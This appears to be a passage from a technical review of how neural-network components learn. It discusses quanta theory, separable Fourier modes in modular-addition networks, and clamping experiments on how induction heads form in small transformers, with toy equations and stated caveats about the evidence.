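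The average of the 13 curves correlated at 0.991 with the transformer's improvement on new numbers. This is weak evidence, since any two curves that rise quickly and then level off correlate strongly. Deleting messages between the quanta made the smaller model much worse, but this doesn't show that the transformer uses the same connections. The researchers have not yet checked whether they would find the same quanta in other runs.

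Their theory allows for some dependence between quanta, because $T_q$ depends on $I$. In the theory, however, the only training history needed is $I$, the set of computations the network has acquired, without the order in which it acquired them. If two networks with the same set and the same training data regularly went on to learn different things, the set would be too coarse a summary.

### Predicting modes from the data

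One can sometimes derive separate modes before training. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, a preprint from October 2026, Wang, Yao and colleagues do this for modular addition in a network with one hidden layer. They split each neuron's weights into Fourier frequencies, which are repeating patterns over the possible numbers. For very small initial weights, every non-zero frequency $r$ approximately obeys

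$$\frac{du_r}{dt} = C\,w_r\,\bar v_r - \lambda u_r ,$$

where $u_r$, $v_r$ and $w_r$ are the strengths of that frequency in the neuron's weights from the first number, from the second number and to the outputs. The bar denotes the complex conjugate, $C$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. Similar equations hold for $v_r$ and $w_r$. No other neuron or frequency appears in them.

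Neurons separate at this stage because the outputs are still close to zero, so the error on each example is almost fixed, whatever any one neuron does. Frequencies separate because, in modular addition, raising the first number by one shifts every answer by one, and a shift does not mix frequencies.

As in deep linear networks, modes that grow separately can look as if they compete. Suppose there is no weight decay, $C=1$, and all three strengths of a frequency are equal. If one frequency starts at 0.010 and another at 0.012, they reach 0.05 and 0.30 by time 80. The ratio between them has grown from 1.2 to 6, although neither has affected the other.

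Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of all pairs of numbers, with random answers for a tenth of them. As the theory predicts, the weights of most neurons shrank towards zero, and the weights of the few that grew were mostly concentrated on one frequency. But the equations apply only while the weights are small. Once the network starts to fit the data, the shared error changes, and every neuron's learning again depends on the others. The separation therefore helps explain how the frequencies emerge, but we can't use it to follow one frequency separately to the end of training.

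Like the work on collective modes and quanta, this is a recent preprint without independent replication.

### Fixing one component while the rest learn

The most direct causal evidence comes from *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), which studied how small transformers with two attention layers learn to copy. Each input contained pictures of two characters, each with a random label, followed by another picture of one of them. The network had to give that character's label.

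Networks solve this task with a three-part induction circuit. An attention head in the first layer copies information about each picture to the position of its label. A head in the second layer then matches the final picture to the right label and copies that label to the output. The loss plateaus for a long time, then falls suddenly when the circuit forms.

Singh and colleagues trained a network with only one active head in the second layer, fixing (clamping) the activations of some parts at ideal values from the start and letting the others learn. With nothing clamped, the loss fell suddenly after about 200,000 steps. With the first-layer part clamped, the fall came after about 75,000 steps, and with the final copying clamped, after about 50,000. When the second-layer head had to learn only the matching or only the copying, the loss fell much more smoothly, with no comparable plateau.

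A product of three numbers behaves similarly. Suppose that a network's output is $abc$ and its target is 1, with squared error. Each number learns at a rate proportional to the product of the other two:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc .$$

If all three start at 0.1, the output reaches 0.5 at time 9.1. It reaches 0.5 at time 2.3 if we fix $c$ at 1, and at time 0.6 if we fix both $b$ and $c$ at 1. Each part can learn before the others finish, but it learns slowly while they are weak.

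The parts of the induction circuit therefore do not have decomposable dynamics, because how fast one forms depends on how far the others have developed. Researchers can still use clamping to work out which part is responsible when a change in the data delays the whole circuit. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of different characters, the matching took longer to learn but the copying did not. Increasing the number of possible labels made the copying much slower and left the matching unaffected.

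The experiment was limited to small transformers and an artificial task. Clamping also gives the remaining parts perfect inputs that they would not have in ordinary training, so the time a part needs on its own differs from the time it needs in the full network.

Singh and colleagues also trained networks with only one of the eight second-layer heads active, starting from the same initial weights each time. Every head learned to solve the task alone, but more slowly than all eight together. The order in which heads formed in the full network only partly matched how quickly they learned when trained alone. Head 3 was the fastest alone and the first to form in the full network, but Head 1, which formed second, was the third slowest alone.
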